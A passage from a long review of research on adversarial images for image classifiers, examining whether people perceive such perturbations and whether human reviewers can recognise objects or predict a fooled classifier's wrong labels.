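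These percentages understate the gap between people and machines, because half of all guesses follow the attack by luck. Suppose a viewer either picks up the influence and follows it, with probability p, or guesses. Then

p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.52

which gives p = 0.04. On this crude model, the perturbation decides about 4 choices in 100 for people at ε = 2, and about 71 in 100 for the network. At the larger values of ε, it decides about 14 in 100 for people.

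The researchers checked how the effect was spread across pictures and found no sign that a few strongly affected pictures were producing the 52% average. They also found no evidence that people responded more to the more conspicuous perturbations, such as texture added to a clear sky.

People still made relatively few errors, even at ε = 16, when Veerabadran and colleagues showed them single altered images and asked for a label. Someone who finds one omelette very slightly more cat-like than another will still call both omelettes. For a reviewer who has to name the object, a bias this small should matter only when the picture was already a close call. Both research teams also worry that someone could subtly alter a politician's photograph to change how trustworthy the person looks, but neither team tested this.

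### Perturbations made with adversarially trained models

The people in these experiments resisted attacks on ordinary, or mostly ordinary, networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared perturbations made using an ordinary network to those made using adversarially trained versions of it.

They limited the total change to the picture and left individual pixel values free to vary. If δᵢ is the change to the i-th colour value, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, then the size of the perturbation is

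‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

This is called the ℓ2 norm. For pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528, and the largest possible distance between two pictures is about 388. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. The main experiments used sizes up to 30, because random noise of that size does not stop people from recognising the object.

An ℓ2 budget of 30 is small compared with the distance between photographs, but not in the sense used for the panda. Spread evenly over the picture, it would change each value by 30/388 of the full range, or about 20 steps out of 255. An attack that changes each value by at most 16 steps (ε = 16) has an ℓ2 norm of at most about 24. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can also concentrate the change in a few places.

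Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for a fifth of a second, and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories, such as dog, frog or crab, with no time limit. In one set of trials, the perturbation only had to push the model away from the correct label. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network at a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had very little effect.

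In another set, the perturbation was designed to push the model towards a particular wrong category. People named that category 60% of the time, where guessing would give about 11%. The ordinary network's perturbations did not have this effect, and nor did simply blending the picture with a photograph from the target category up to the same budget.

The results held even when the starting pictures were not carefully chosen. With arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, people named the target 55% of the time. When the starting picture was random noise, they named it 70% of the time, although the resulting pictures were often unconvincing for some categories. Noise contains no animal that could be partly changed into another, so the perturbation alone must have supplied the evidence for the category in the pictures made from noise.

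People were still harder to fool than a second adversarially trained network, typically needing a perturbation about twice as large before their answers changed as often. The short exposure probably isn't the main reason people were fooled, because varying it between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference. But the experiments did not test unlimited viewing, and a reviewer may look for much longer than 0.8 seconds.

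Adversarial training stops a network from relying much on the non-robust patterns that people tend not to see. To fool the trained network, an attacker has to alter more substantial features, which people are more likely to use as well. Fewer attacks succeed, but those that do are more likely to mislead the person checking its output.

### Why would a perturbation contain anything a person can read?

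A perturbation viewed on its own usually looks like coloured static. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that each network's perturbation contains some features a person would recognise, but that the set is incomplete and obscured by noise specific to that network. If so, averaging the perturbations from many networks should cancel the noise and fill in the missing features.

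They took 200 photographs in 20 classes and attacked each one using 270 networks. For each network, they repeated the attack on ten copies of the photograph with a little random noise added. They then averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. Averaging shrinks noise that varies independently from network to network by a factor of about √270, or 16, while preserving anything the networks share.

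Menn and colleagues rescaled the averaged perturbations to make them visible and displayed them without the photographs. Twelve people labelled each set of 50, choosing from the 20 classes. After the researchers discarded the best and worst scorer in each set, the average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

The participants were naming the object in the original photograph. These attacks only had to make the networks misclassify the object, and they did so partly by adding a faint negative of it. The averaged perturbation for a shark has a shark's outline with light and dark reversed, so adding it to the photograph lowers the real shark's contrast. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. It would make an object slightly harder to recognise but would not suggest a different one.

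An attack aimed at a particular wrong label can instead add features of the target, which is called the generation effect. A Siamese cat altered towards "tiger" gained orange fur and stronger stripes, and a hen altered towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. But the effect was clear only when the two classes were similar. Attacks on different networks make a car slightly more snake-like in different ways, and these changes cancel out when averaged.

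The part of the perturbation that people can recognise also causes much of the drop in accuracy. Four test networks labelled 81.8% of the clean photographs correctly. An averaged perturbation that changed every value by about 5 steps cut this to 13.2%. When the researchers kept only the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline, accuracy was 32% to 37%, depending on the attack. When they kept only the background part, it was 61% to 69%, even though the background covered a larger area. This comparison overcounts the recognisable part, because it includes everything inside the outline, and some of that is noise.

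The 80.7% figure is little evidence of what people can see in an ordinary attacked picture. Menn and colleagues also tested a machine classifier in place of human viewers. It scored 56% with the averaged perturbation but only 5.5%, no better than guessing, with a perturbation from a single network. The shapes are present in some statistical sense, but they become recognisable only after averaging across hundreds of networks.

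This account helps explain the human experiments. The perturbations in the brief-glimpse study had to fool ten networks at once, which favours features the networks share over the quirks of any one network. Menn and colleagues also argue that adversarial training has a similar effect to averaging, because it discourages a network from relying on noisy details and makes it spread its weights more evenly. That would explain why a single adversarially trained network was enough to change what people reported.

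Some networks are more likely than others to produce perturbations of this kind. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 networks and compared where the attacks changed each image with maps of the parts that people find useful for recognising the object, such as an animal's face. More accurate networks needed larger changes before they failed (a rank correlation of 0.70), but the changes matched the human maps less well (−0.53). The correlation between the changes and the maps was −0.15 for the most accurate network and 0.38 for a less accurate one, MixNet-L. Adversarially trained networks had moderate values.

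If that pattern has continued, successful attacks on today's ordinary models may be more visible than older ones but less likely to interfere with human recognition. The evidence is indirect, because a map of important regions cannot show whether people would misread the picture. It also partly conflicts with a result from Veerabadran and colleagues. Linsley and colleagues found that attacks on vision transformers, a newer type of network, matched the human maps less well than attacks on older convolutional networks. But when Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to choose between perturbations from the two types, people more often picked the transformer one as looking like the target class.

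The two measures may capture different things, since one records where the changes fall and the other records what the result looks like. The transformer-style perturbations contained more edges, and people had a weak tendency to prefer the copy with stronger edges (a correlation of 0.16).

### The images that beat the best model

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether people can still name the object when an attack fools a strong adversarially trained classifier, a question closer to a reviewer's job.

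The researchers used the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, so they look blurred even before an attack. The researchers attacked their own classifier, the most robust one for this test at the time, with a standard combination of four methods at ε = 8. The classifier labelled 7,371 of the attacked pictures correctly and 2,629 incorrectly.

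Three members of the research team then labelled those 2,629 pictures, rating their confidence in each answer as low or high, and afterwards did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 labelled the attacked pictures as a fourth rater.

The paper gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% on all 10,000 attacked pictures. Nobody labelled all 10,000, however. The researchers assumed that people would get every one of the other 7,371 right. Working backwards gives the accuracy on the pictures that people did label:

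9,046 − 7,371 = 1,675 correct

1,675 / 2,629 ≈ 64%

The second figure is more useful for judging human review because the classifier got every one of these pictures wrong. People working independently got almost two thirds of them right, and GPT-4 got 44% right.

The overall figure of 90.46% assumes that people got all 7,371 of the other pictures right, which is favourable to them. The attack could have made some of those pictures hard for people without fooling the classifier. If people had got 95% of the 7,371 right, the overall figure would fall to about 87%.

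However, people would have made some of the mistakes in the hard set even without the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the clean versions. People therefore scored about 85% or 89% on the clean versions, depending on whether that figure is a proportion or percentage points. At those rates, they would have got about 300 to 400 of these pictures wrong without the attack, compared with about 950 with it, so the attack added about 550 to 650 mistakes.

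There are good reasons not to apply the 64% to other settings. The three raters knew the dataset and what the study was about. Eight steps of change can affect a picture with so few pixels more than a large photograph, which gives viewers many more details to use. The attacked model was also adversarially trained, and perturbations made against such models affect people most. In the experiments with larger photographs and mostly ordinary networks, people made relatively few labelling errors even at twice this ε.

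### Are the misread pictures human errors?

Bartoldson and colleagues argue that many of these pictures no longer fit their original labels. In one of their examples, a photograph of a horse looks like something else after the attack. If the picture now shows a dog, "dog" is a reasonable answer, and marking it wrong understates the accuracy of both people and classifiers.

They classified 727 of the 2,629 pictures as invalid. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. This rule allows for lucky guesses by raters who don't recognise the picture.

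Removing the invalid pictures raises the classifier's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. The human score was bound to rise somewhat, because a picture counts as invalid if the raters mostly got it wrong, so the 96.46% is not independent evidence that people are robust. The published figures imply that the average person got about 83% of the valid pictures right and about 14% of the invalid ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A new group of raters would have been needed to show that the 727 pictures are unreadable and that these three people weren't just unlucky or careless with some of them.

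Whether to count the invalid pictures as errors depends on what the label is for. A benchmark is supposed to measure how well a model classifies the picture it is given. Developers learn nothing useful from penalising a model for labelling a picture "dog" when everyone sees a dog, so it makes sense to leave the picture out. Bartoldson and colleagues were interested in this use.

A reviewer usually needs to know what was in front of the camera. If it was a horse and the reviewer reports a dog, the attack has worked, even if the report was reasonable. Excluding such pictures from the human score would hide the cases in which the safeguard failed. Human review should therefore be judged by the 64% score, which includes the invalid pictures.

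Elsayed and colleagues faced the same problem, so they kept the changes small enough that people with unlimited time would generally still give the original label. This let them claim that they had fooled hurried viewers rather than turned the picture into something else. They warned that anyone trying to fool people who have no time limit would need a better way to establish the correct label than asking people. The CIFAR-10 study had this difficulty because it used the same raters' answers both to score people and to decide which pictures were fair.

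Bartoldson and colleagues call 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 284, deceptive, meaning that most of the human raters gave the same wrong label as the classifier. The rest are ambiguous, with no clear object. A reviewer can respond to an ambiguous picture by asking for a better one, though this test did not offer that option. With a deceptive picture, the reviewer agrees with the classifier, so even independent review does not catch the error. Roughly one in nine of the attacks that beat the classifier in this study were deceptive. They had the same practical effect as a content forgery, though their perturbations stayed within the usual pixel limit.

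Bartoldson and colleagues also trained many classifiers of different sizes and used them to project how accuracy would grow with more computing power and better data. The projected accuracy levelled off near 90%, about the same as their estimate for people. They see this as support for their view, because pictures that no longer show their labelled object would limit the accuracy of both people and classifiers. The match is suggestive, but the human estimate depends on the untested assumption about the 7,371 easier pictures, and the projection extends far beyond any classifier trained so far.

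### When the machine is right and people are lost

An attacker can also reverse the usual goal. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, describes alterations that are large and obvious to people but leave the classifier's correct label in place. The usual attack requires a small change and a new label. This one requires

‖x′ − x‖₂ > ε and f(x′) = y

where x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, f the classifier and y the correct label. Here ε is a minimum, measured with the ℓ2 norm. The method repeatedly adjusts the picture to keep the classifier confident in y, and pushes the picture back out whenever it gets too close to the original. The results are not adversarial inputs in the usual sense, because the classifier gets them right, but they test the assumption that people can read whatever a machine can read.

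Borji tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures with five participants, who could answer "cannot tell". For comparison, they also saw pictures with random noise of the same size.

| Size of change (ℓ2) | Same size spread evenly, in steps of 1/255 | Correct, altered pictures | Correct, plain noise | "Cannot tell", altered pictures | Judgements, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% | 85% | 7% | 40 |
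| 2.5 | 12 | 88% | 81% | 0% | 17 |
| 5 | 23 | 63% | 50% | 11% | 19 |
| 8 | 37 | 37% | 44% | 37% | 19 |
| 12 | 55 | 9% | 8% | 78% | 23 |
| 16 | 74 | 8% | 5% | 83% | 12 |

The classifier's accuracy was 100% throughout, with a confidence close to 1. At the largest change, people were right once in 12 judgements.

This pilot study collected only 260 judgements, so most of the individual percentages are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 63% figure runs from 42% to 84%. The decline from 88% to 8% is too large to be due to chance, but a decline is unsurprising because the largest changes reduce the picture to coloured noise. People did about as badly with plain noise of the same size, and the study is too small to show that the attack's pattern affects them any differently.

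The classifier scored 100% because the method searches for pictures that it will label correctly, and Borji kept only those, so the score doesn't show that it recognises the objects better than people do. A second network, which had no part in the search, got 48.5% of the most heavily altered pictures right, still well above the 14.5% it managed with plain noise. Some information about the object had therefore survived in a form that another machine could use and people mostly could not.

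In independent review, the person and the classifier would disagree about these pictures, and the classifier would be right. The reviewer would usually at least know that something was wrong with the picture, since people chose "cannot tell" for 83% of the most altered ones and seldom named the wrong object. Two standard checks based on the classifier's output scores flagged none of the altered pictures, so a system that refers only low-confidence cases to a person would never have sent them for review.

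## Can people tell which wrong label a fooled machine will give?

A person who can name every object in a set of attacked pictures may still not know which wrong labels a classifier gave them. Zhou and Firestone ran the best-known experiments on whether people can guess those labels, and concluded that people are better at it than researchers had assumed. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data, ran five experiments of their own, and concluded that people and current networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways. The two teams mostly accept the same raw numbers, but disagree about which ones to report and what the agreement between people's and machines' labels means.

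### Thinking like a machine

Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that labels pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. Participants saw pictures that had produced surprising answers and had to guess the machine's answers. The researchers recruited 200 people online for each of the first seven experiments and 400 for the last.

Four of the eight experiments used the same 48 fooling images. A program had evolved these patterns until AlexNet, an influential early network, confidently labelled them as familiar objects such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". In the first experiment, people chose between the machine's label and a label taken at random from the other 47 images. They chose the machine's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In the second, the alternative was the machine's own second choice, so for a round golden blob people chose between "bagel" and "pretzel".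 In the third, people chose from all 48 labels at once. The fourth used the same 48 labels but asked people what they would call the picture, without mentioning the machine.

Another experiment used eight fooling images that look like television static. Participants saw all eight together, along with a label such as "robin" and five real photographs of robins, and picked the static image that matched best.

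The other three experiments used altered versions of recognisable things:

- For 100 handwritten digits, made with the attack by Papernot and colleagues, people had to say which digit the machine had read, with the original digit ruled out.
- For 22 photographs with a LaVAN patch in one corner, they chose between the machine's label and a label from another picture in the set.
- For 106 computer-rendered objects, they made the same kind of choice after seeing three views of each. A texture on the object's surface made a network misread it from several angles, so that an orange, for example, became a power drill.

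In every experiment, between 81% and 98% of participants matched the machine at above-chance rates. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% did.

### Above chance, but how far above?

The 88% is the share of people who did better than a guesser would on average, not the share of answers that matched the machine's. With 48 images and 48 labels, a guesser would match the machine about once. Dujmović and colleagues point out that anyone who matched it twice therefore counted as agreeing, even after disagreeing on the other 46 images. Half of the people with exactly one match also counted as agreeing.

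They worked out how a group of blindfolded participants would score under this rule. The chance of exactly k matches is

P(k) = C(48, k) × (1/48)ᵏ × (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to pick k images out of 48. This gives about 37% of the group one match and 26% two or more, so the rule would count 26% plus half of 37%, or about 45%, as agreeing with the machine.

The rule also lets a small skill produce a very high score. By the same formula, people with a 5% chance of matching the machine on any given image would score about 81%, and people with a 10% chance would score about 98%. A result of 88% therefore shows that the skill is widespread but gives little information about its size.

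Mean agreement, the average share of images on which a person matches the machine, was about 10% when people chose from 48 labels, or just under five images per person. Chance agreement would be about 2%. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the images.

| Pictures and alternatives | Options | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Chance level | Beyond guessing |
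|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, random alternative | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Fooling images, machine's second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
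| Photographs with a patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| Rendered objects | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

The means come from Dujmović and colleagues. The last column corrects for lucky guesses in the same crude way as for the altered omelettes, to make experiments with different numbers of options easier to compare. People did best with patches and with fooling images that had a random alternative. They did worst with altered digits, although 89% of participants in that experiment counted as above chance.

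*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post rather than a peer-reviewed paper, counts only the participants whose individual scores were statistically distinguishable from guessing. They made up 81% of participants in the first experiment, but only 31% when the alternative was the machine's second choice and 47% with 48 labels. Fewer than 5% of people would pass this test by guessing, so even 31% is well above chance.

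The post's lowest figures (8% for static, 15% for digits and 16% for rendered objects) are less informative because its code uses a stricter threshold for these experiments, with 99% confidence intervals instead of 95%. Each person also made only eight choices about the static images and had to get five right to pass.

### Where the agreement comes from

People's agreement with the network varied widely across the 48 fooling images, which the averages don't show. In the 48-label task, Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement on 21 images was at or below chance. But a few images looked like the object the network named. One that it called "chainlink fence" does look like a chainlink fence, so the label hardly counts as a machine error.

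Other images fell in between, with features that fit the machine's label but also fit many others. An orange curve, for example, fits a volcano, but also a lighter or a table lamp. For about three quarters of the images, people's most common choice was not the machine's label, and the machine's label ranked ninth or tenth in popularity on average. Zhou and Firestone had reported that the machine's label was among the five most popular for 63% of the images. Both findings can be true because a minority of images on which the machine's label ranked very low would pull down its average rank.

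People also matched the machine's label about equally often whether they were asked to guess its answer (10.1% of images) or to say what the picture was (10.0%). Zhou and Firestone took this to mean that the agreement is general and doesn't depend on unusual instructions. But *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* points out that the same result would appear if people ignored the instructions about the machine and just described the picture. On that reading, the experiments with fooling images measured how much the patterns look like objects, and participants needed no insight into the machine.

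According to the same post, in the digit experiment "everyone just said everything was an 8". People do seem to have chosen 8 far too often, perhaps because stray marks tend to make a digit look more like an 8. But if each digit is the machine's answer equally often, somebody who always says 8 will match the machine about as often as somebody who guesses at random, so this habit can't explain agreement above chance. The average of 16% therefore probably reflects a little real information about the machine's answers.

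### Harder alternatives and other images

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people used rough features such as colour to rule out unsuitable labels. If so, they should agree with the machine less often when every label on the list suits the picture.

The researchers showed people ten of the 48 fooling images, each with four labels to choose from. One group of 100 people saw the machine's label with three random ones. Another 100 saw it with three competing labels, chosen for sharing some visible feature with the picture. For the orange curve, the choices were "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People picked the machine's label 49.8% of the time against random labels and 28.5% against competing ones, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The network had assigned its label with more than 99% confidence from a set of 1,000 that included all the competing labels.

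The next experiment used different images from the same categories. The program that evolved the fooling images had made five per category, and the network was equally confident about all of them. A separate group of 100 people picked the image in each category that looked most like the object and the one that looked least like it. New participants then labelled either the best or the worst images, choosing between the network's label and three random ones. Their agreement with the network was far above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst. One image that the network called "tile roof" had produced 75% agreement in the earlier experiment, while a different "tile roof" image produced about 17%. Someone who correctly guesses the machine's label for one image may therefore fail to guess it for another image with the same label.

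For some kinds of fooling image, people could rarely tell which label the machine had given. When participants chose among ten labels, they picked the machine's label about 26% of the time for images made to fool networks trained on photographs. For images made to fool a network that classifies digits, they picked it 13.5% of the time if the images had regular patterns and 10.4% of the time, no better than guessing, if the images looked like noise.

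Dujmović and colleagues then made their own static images by adjusting random pixels until a network reached 99% confidence in a chosen label. People saw three of these images at a time, alongside photographs of the target object, and had to pick the image that matched. They performed at chance, and no single image produced agreement significantly above chance. The static images in Zhou and Firestone's experiment came from an evolutionary program and often had a small object-like shape near the centre. Whether people can recognise anything in images that look like static can therefore vary between sets.

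The fifth experiment addressed an objection from the reviewers that networks often disagree with each other about fooling images, so disagreement between people and one network might not mean much. The researchers selected 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People still did well when the alternatives were random labels, but did slightly worse than chance when the alternatives were competing labels.

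This time, the researchers asked 20 other people to suggest names for each image and used the suggestions as a guide in choosing the competing labels. The low score is therefore less surprising, because participants had to prefer the machine's label to ones like those people had already come up with. The score would also have been higher if one of the researchers had not removed the images that plainly showed the labelled object.

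### The case for Zhou and Firestone

Firestone reviewed the critique for the journal *eLife*, which published his signed comments with the replies from Dujmović and colleagues. His main defence is that the original paper had a modest aim. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who made the fooling images, had described them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" without testing any people. He argues that counting how many participants beat chance is a reasonable way to refute that claim, and compares it to testing a diet described as totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is false, even if most of them lose only a pound.

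He also notes that, by the critics' own calculations, mean agreement was above chance in all of the original experiments. With the critics' competing labels, agreement fell only to 28.5%, still significantly above the 25% expected by chance. The 48-label task was deliberately difficult, and people often answered within a few seconds, too quickly to have read the whole list.

Dujmović and colleagues reply that Nguyen's team claimed only that making unrecognisable images is possible, and noted that some of theirs were recognisable once the viewer knew the label. They point out that the original paper made stronger claims. It described "surprisingly universal agreement" with the machine and called human intuition a surprisingly reliable guide to its errors.

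The best evidence that people used more than rough resemblance comes from the experiment in which they chose between the machine's first and second choices of label. A golden blob is about as similar in colour to a pretzel as to a bagel, but people still favoured the machine's first choice, with a mean agreement of 61.6%. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" that separate the two labels.

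That conclusion depends on the network's second choice being a close competitor to its first, and Dujmović and colleagues doubt that it was. The network typically assigned more than 99% confidence to its first choice, leaving less than 1% for the other 999 labels combined, so the second-ranked label need not look plausible to a person. When the researchers chose alternatives that did look plausible, most of the agreement disappeared.

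Firestone objects that the experiment was close to circular, since people had picked labels that appealed to people and then found that other people liked them. He adds that the original paper never claimed people would rank the machine's label first out of 1,000. Both points are fair and limit what the experiment can show about human vision in general. They matter less for a reviewer, who has no list of options and can only consider labels that the picture brings to mind. Labels that people find appealing are therefore the right ones to test against the machine's.

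Firestone is therefore right on the narrower point that many fooling images contain something people can use, and it was wrong to call all of them unrecognisable. But a safeguard depends on how often people get the answer right, and the reanalysis is more useful for judging that.

Firestone accepted that people were at chance with the critics' new static images, and called that experiment the most interesting part of their paper. He would attribute the result to the limits of human eyesight. Zhou and Firestone had given the same reason for doubting that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. The reviewer has no basis for guessing the label, whether the cause is eyesight or something deeper.

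### Reading the digit and guessing the machine's answer

In an earlier study, *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples* (2018), Harding, Rajivan and colleagues showed people the same kind of altered digits but asked for the true digit. They recruited 300 people for each of two experiments and set no time limit. The first experiment used Papernot's targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. People correctly named 94.2% of the altered digits and 96.8% of the unaltered ones.

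Zhou and Firestone's participants matched the machine's answer 16% of the time on digits from the same attack. The two studies used different people and selected their digits differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is very large. People could read nearly all of these digits but were only slightly better than guessing at identifying the machine's wrong label.

The second experiment by Harding and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method without a target, so any wrong label counted as a success. People's accuracy fell to 82.7%, compared with 97.8% for unaltered digits. The researchers concluded that untargeted attacks interfere more with human perception than targeted ones. But the untargeted attack also changed the digits far more, which could explain the lower accuracy even if the lack of a target had no effect. The researchers added up the changes in brightness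 over all 784 pixels, counting a change from black to white as 1. The total averaged 54 for the targeted attack and 296 for the untargeted one, or about 7% and 38% of the full range per pixel.

Nobody in this study had to guess the machine's label, but one task came close. People saw an altered digit next to a clean example of the digit the network had classified it as, and said whether the two were the same. They correctly answered "different" for 99.7% of the targeted pairs and 94.8% of the untargeted ones, so they rarely saw the network's answer in the altered digit. They also rated the untargeted pairs as somewhat more similar than the targeted ones. The study had no pairs with an unrelated third digit, so it can't show whether the attack made the picture look more like the network's answer or whether heavy noise makes all digits look more alike.

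The wrong label is probably harder to predict when an attack doesn't aim for a particular one. All of Zhou and Firestone's images came from targeted attacks, which can leave traces of the target in the picture. Menn and colleagues found that untargeted attacks work partly by weakening the real object, and it is hard to tell from a faded shark what the network will call it.

### What would a reviewer gain?

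Participants in these experiments had a lot of help. They knew the machine had given a surprising answer, and the machine's label was always among the options. In several experiments they also saw photographs of the candidate objects. When the picture showed a real object, its real name was usually not on the list, so a person looking at an altered daisy couldn't choose "daisy".

Reviewers at work usually aren't told that the machine was fooled, and the machine may have 1,000 labels to choose from. People are also unsure of their answers, even with a short list of labels. In *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) asked people to rate their confidence in each answer, and the ratings were far below the network's 99.6% confidence.

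Most forms of review also don't require predicting the wrong label, since recognition can be enough. The skill could help someone who finds evidence of tampering before the machine has processed the object, as in Zhou and Firestone's example of odd marks on a speed-limit sign, and who might want to know whether the likely misreading is dangerous. If people did as well with road signs as with the handwritten digits, which each had nine possible misreadings, they would guess the right misreading for about 16 out of 100 signs, compared with 11 by guessing blindly. Closing the road or replacing the sign would be safer than relying on such a guess.

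Visible patches are the most promising case for guessing the machine's wrong label. LaVAN reports that its patches sometimes look like tiny versions of the target object, and a person who spots a miniature milk can in the corner of a photograph has a good clue to the machine's answer. But the 73.5% agreement came from people choosing between two labels, with example photographs of both. An attacker can also use a less revealing patch, such as the nearly invisible one by Dutta and Zhang.

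Zhou and Firestone found that people's agreement with the machine on the static images rose during the task, from about 23% on the first trial to about 35% on the eighth, according to a straight line fitted to the results. They suggest that familiarity helps people anticipate the machine. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* offers the alternative explanation that participants may have ruled out images they had already used, since all eight stayed on the screen throughout and each was the answer once. Elimination would help someone who had already recognised a few of the images, though not someone who was purely guessing. Testing whether training improves people's guesses would require new images on every trial.

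All of these experiments started with pictures for which the machine had already given a surprising answer. A reviewer would first have to identify those pictures, and would face the same difficulty with unaltered photographs.

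## Can people tell when a machine is about to fail?

Natural adversarial images are unaltered, so they test whether people can anticipate a classifier's mistakes without any tampering to notice. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard collection, ImageNet-A. Its categories come from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs commonly used to train and test image classifiers. The team chose the pictures by "adversarial filtration", which means collecting ordinary photographs and keeping those that a classifier gets wrong. Other classifiers tended to fail on them too. DenseNet-121, a network that does well on ordinary ImageNet pictures, labelled only about 2% correctly.

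Filtration makes the collection good for studying failures but useless for estimating how common they are, since the easy pictures have all gone.

### Which photographs will fail?

Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *When will AI misclassify?*, asked what ordinary people know about such errors. Their examples include a bird casting a shadow, which a machine might label "sundial", and a straw beach umbrella, which it might label "broom".

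In the first of five experiments, people accurately predicted which natural photographs machines would misclassify. They could have done this just by picking out odd-looking pictures. A machine is more likely to misclassify a bird in a strange pose than a bird on a branch, and a person can see that without knowing what label the machine will give. The next three experiments therefore tested whether people could predict how the machine would misclassify the picture. They could, which Nartker and colleagues take as evidence that people do more than notice that a picture is unusual.

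In these four experiments, people chose between two options. In the fifth, people saw pictures one at a time in a continuous stream, which is closer to a reviewer's work, and could still anticipate the errors. Nartker and colleagues suggest that people have a sense of how hard a photograph is to classify, and that this sense could help teams of people and machines.

The result is plausible for this kind of image. A straw umbrella visibly resembles a broom because it has a pole and bristles, whereas nothing visible in the altered panda suggests a gibbon. But natural adversarial images are extreme cases because they fool a wide variety of classifiers. A photograph that fools only the classifier a reviewer is checking may contain far fewer visible clues to the error. People can also beat chance reliably and still be wrong most of the time, as Dujmović and colleagues' dispute with Zhou and Firestone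 over fooling images showed.

### What will this classifier answer?

Folke and colleagues got a much less encouraging result when they asked people to predict the answers of one classifier, ResNet-50. They tested 160 people on 89 photographs. These included 30 ordinary ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, 29 ordinary ones that it had labelled incorrectly, and 30 natural adversarial images that it had also labelled incorrectly.

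On each trial, the participant chose between two labels, one of which was always the true one. The other was the classifier's wrong label if it had erred, or the label ResNet-50 was most likely to confuse with the true one if it had been right. A participant who ignored the classifier and always named the object correctly would therefore score 100% on the images it got right and 0% on those it got wrong.

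The paper reports its results as coefficients from a logistic regression, which can be turned into approximate probabilities. If s is the sum of the coefficients that apply to a case, the probability of predicting the machine's answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

For an adversarial image with no explanation, s is −1.06:

1 / (1 + e^1.06) ≈ 0.26

For a photograph that the classifier got right, s rises by 4.64 to 3.58, so p ≈ 0.97. Two of the four groups also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier's answer. For adversarial images, the maps raise s by 1.01 to −0.05, so p ≈ 0.49. For correctly classified photographs, the maps also add 1.01, but a correction subtracts 1.71, so s = 2.88 and p ≈ 0.95.

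| Explanation shown | Machine wrong, adversarial image | Machine wrong, ordinary image | Machine right, ordinary image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Saliency maps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Example photographs | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

These are estimates for a typical participant and a typical category, so the raw averages may differ a little.

When the classifier was wrong, people without help still expected it to give the true label about three times out of four, so their predictions were much worse than chance. Its errors on natural adversarial images were no harder to predict than its ordinary errors. Folke and colleagues had expected natural adversarial images to be harder to predict than artificially altered ones, which often have visible distortions, but the experiment didn't include any altered images.

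### Why people expect the machine to agree with them

An earlier experiment by much the same team explains the pattern. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people expect a machine to judge a picture as they do. The paper calls this belief projection and relates it to a habit that psychologists have found in predictions about other people.

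A comparison group of 76 people saw about 150 photographs each, with no explanations, and chose which of two labels ResNet-50 had given each one. They predicted the model's label 85% of the time when it was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong.

A little algebra shows why good eyesight can be a handicap here. Suppose a person always predicts that the machine will give the label they would give themselves, and suppose they are right about a share a of the pictures. With two options, they then predict

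a of the machine's correct answers, and 1 − a of its errors

because they match an error only when they make the same one. Someone who recognises 70% of the pictures will match 30% of the machine's errors, and someone who recognises all of them will match none. A person who clearly sees an accordion has no reason to think of a breastplate.

Projection doesn't fully explain these results, though. If the two sets of pictures were equally hard, a person who predicted 85% of the correct answers by projection alone should match only 15% of the errors. Yang and colleagues' participants matched 33%. Folke and colleagues' participants should have matched about 3%, but matched 26%. Either the pictures that fooled the classifier were also harder for people, or people foresaw some of the errors. Neither experiment asked participants what they thought the pictures showed, so it is hard to tell these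 explanations apart.

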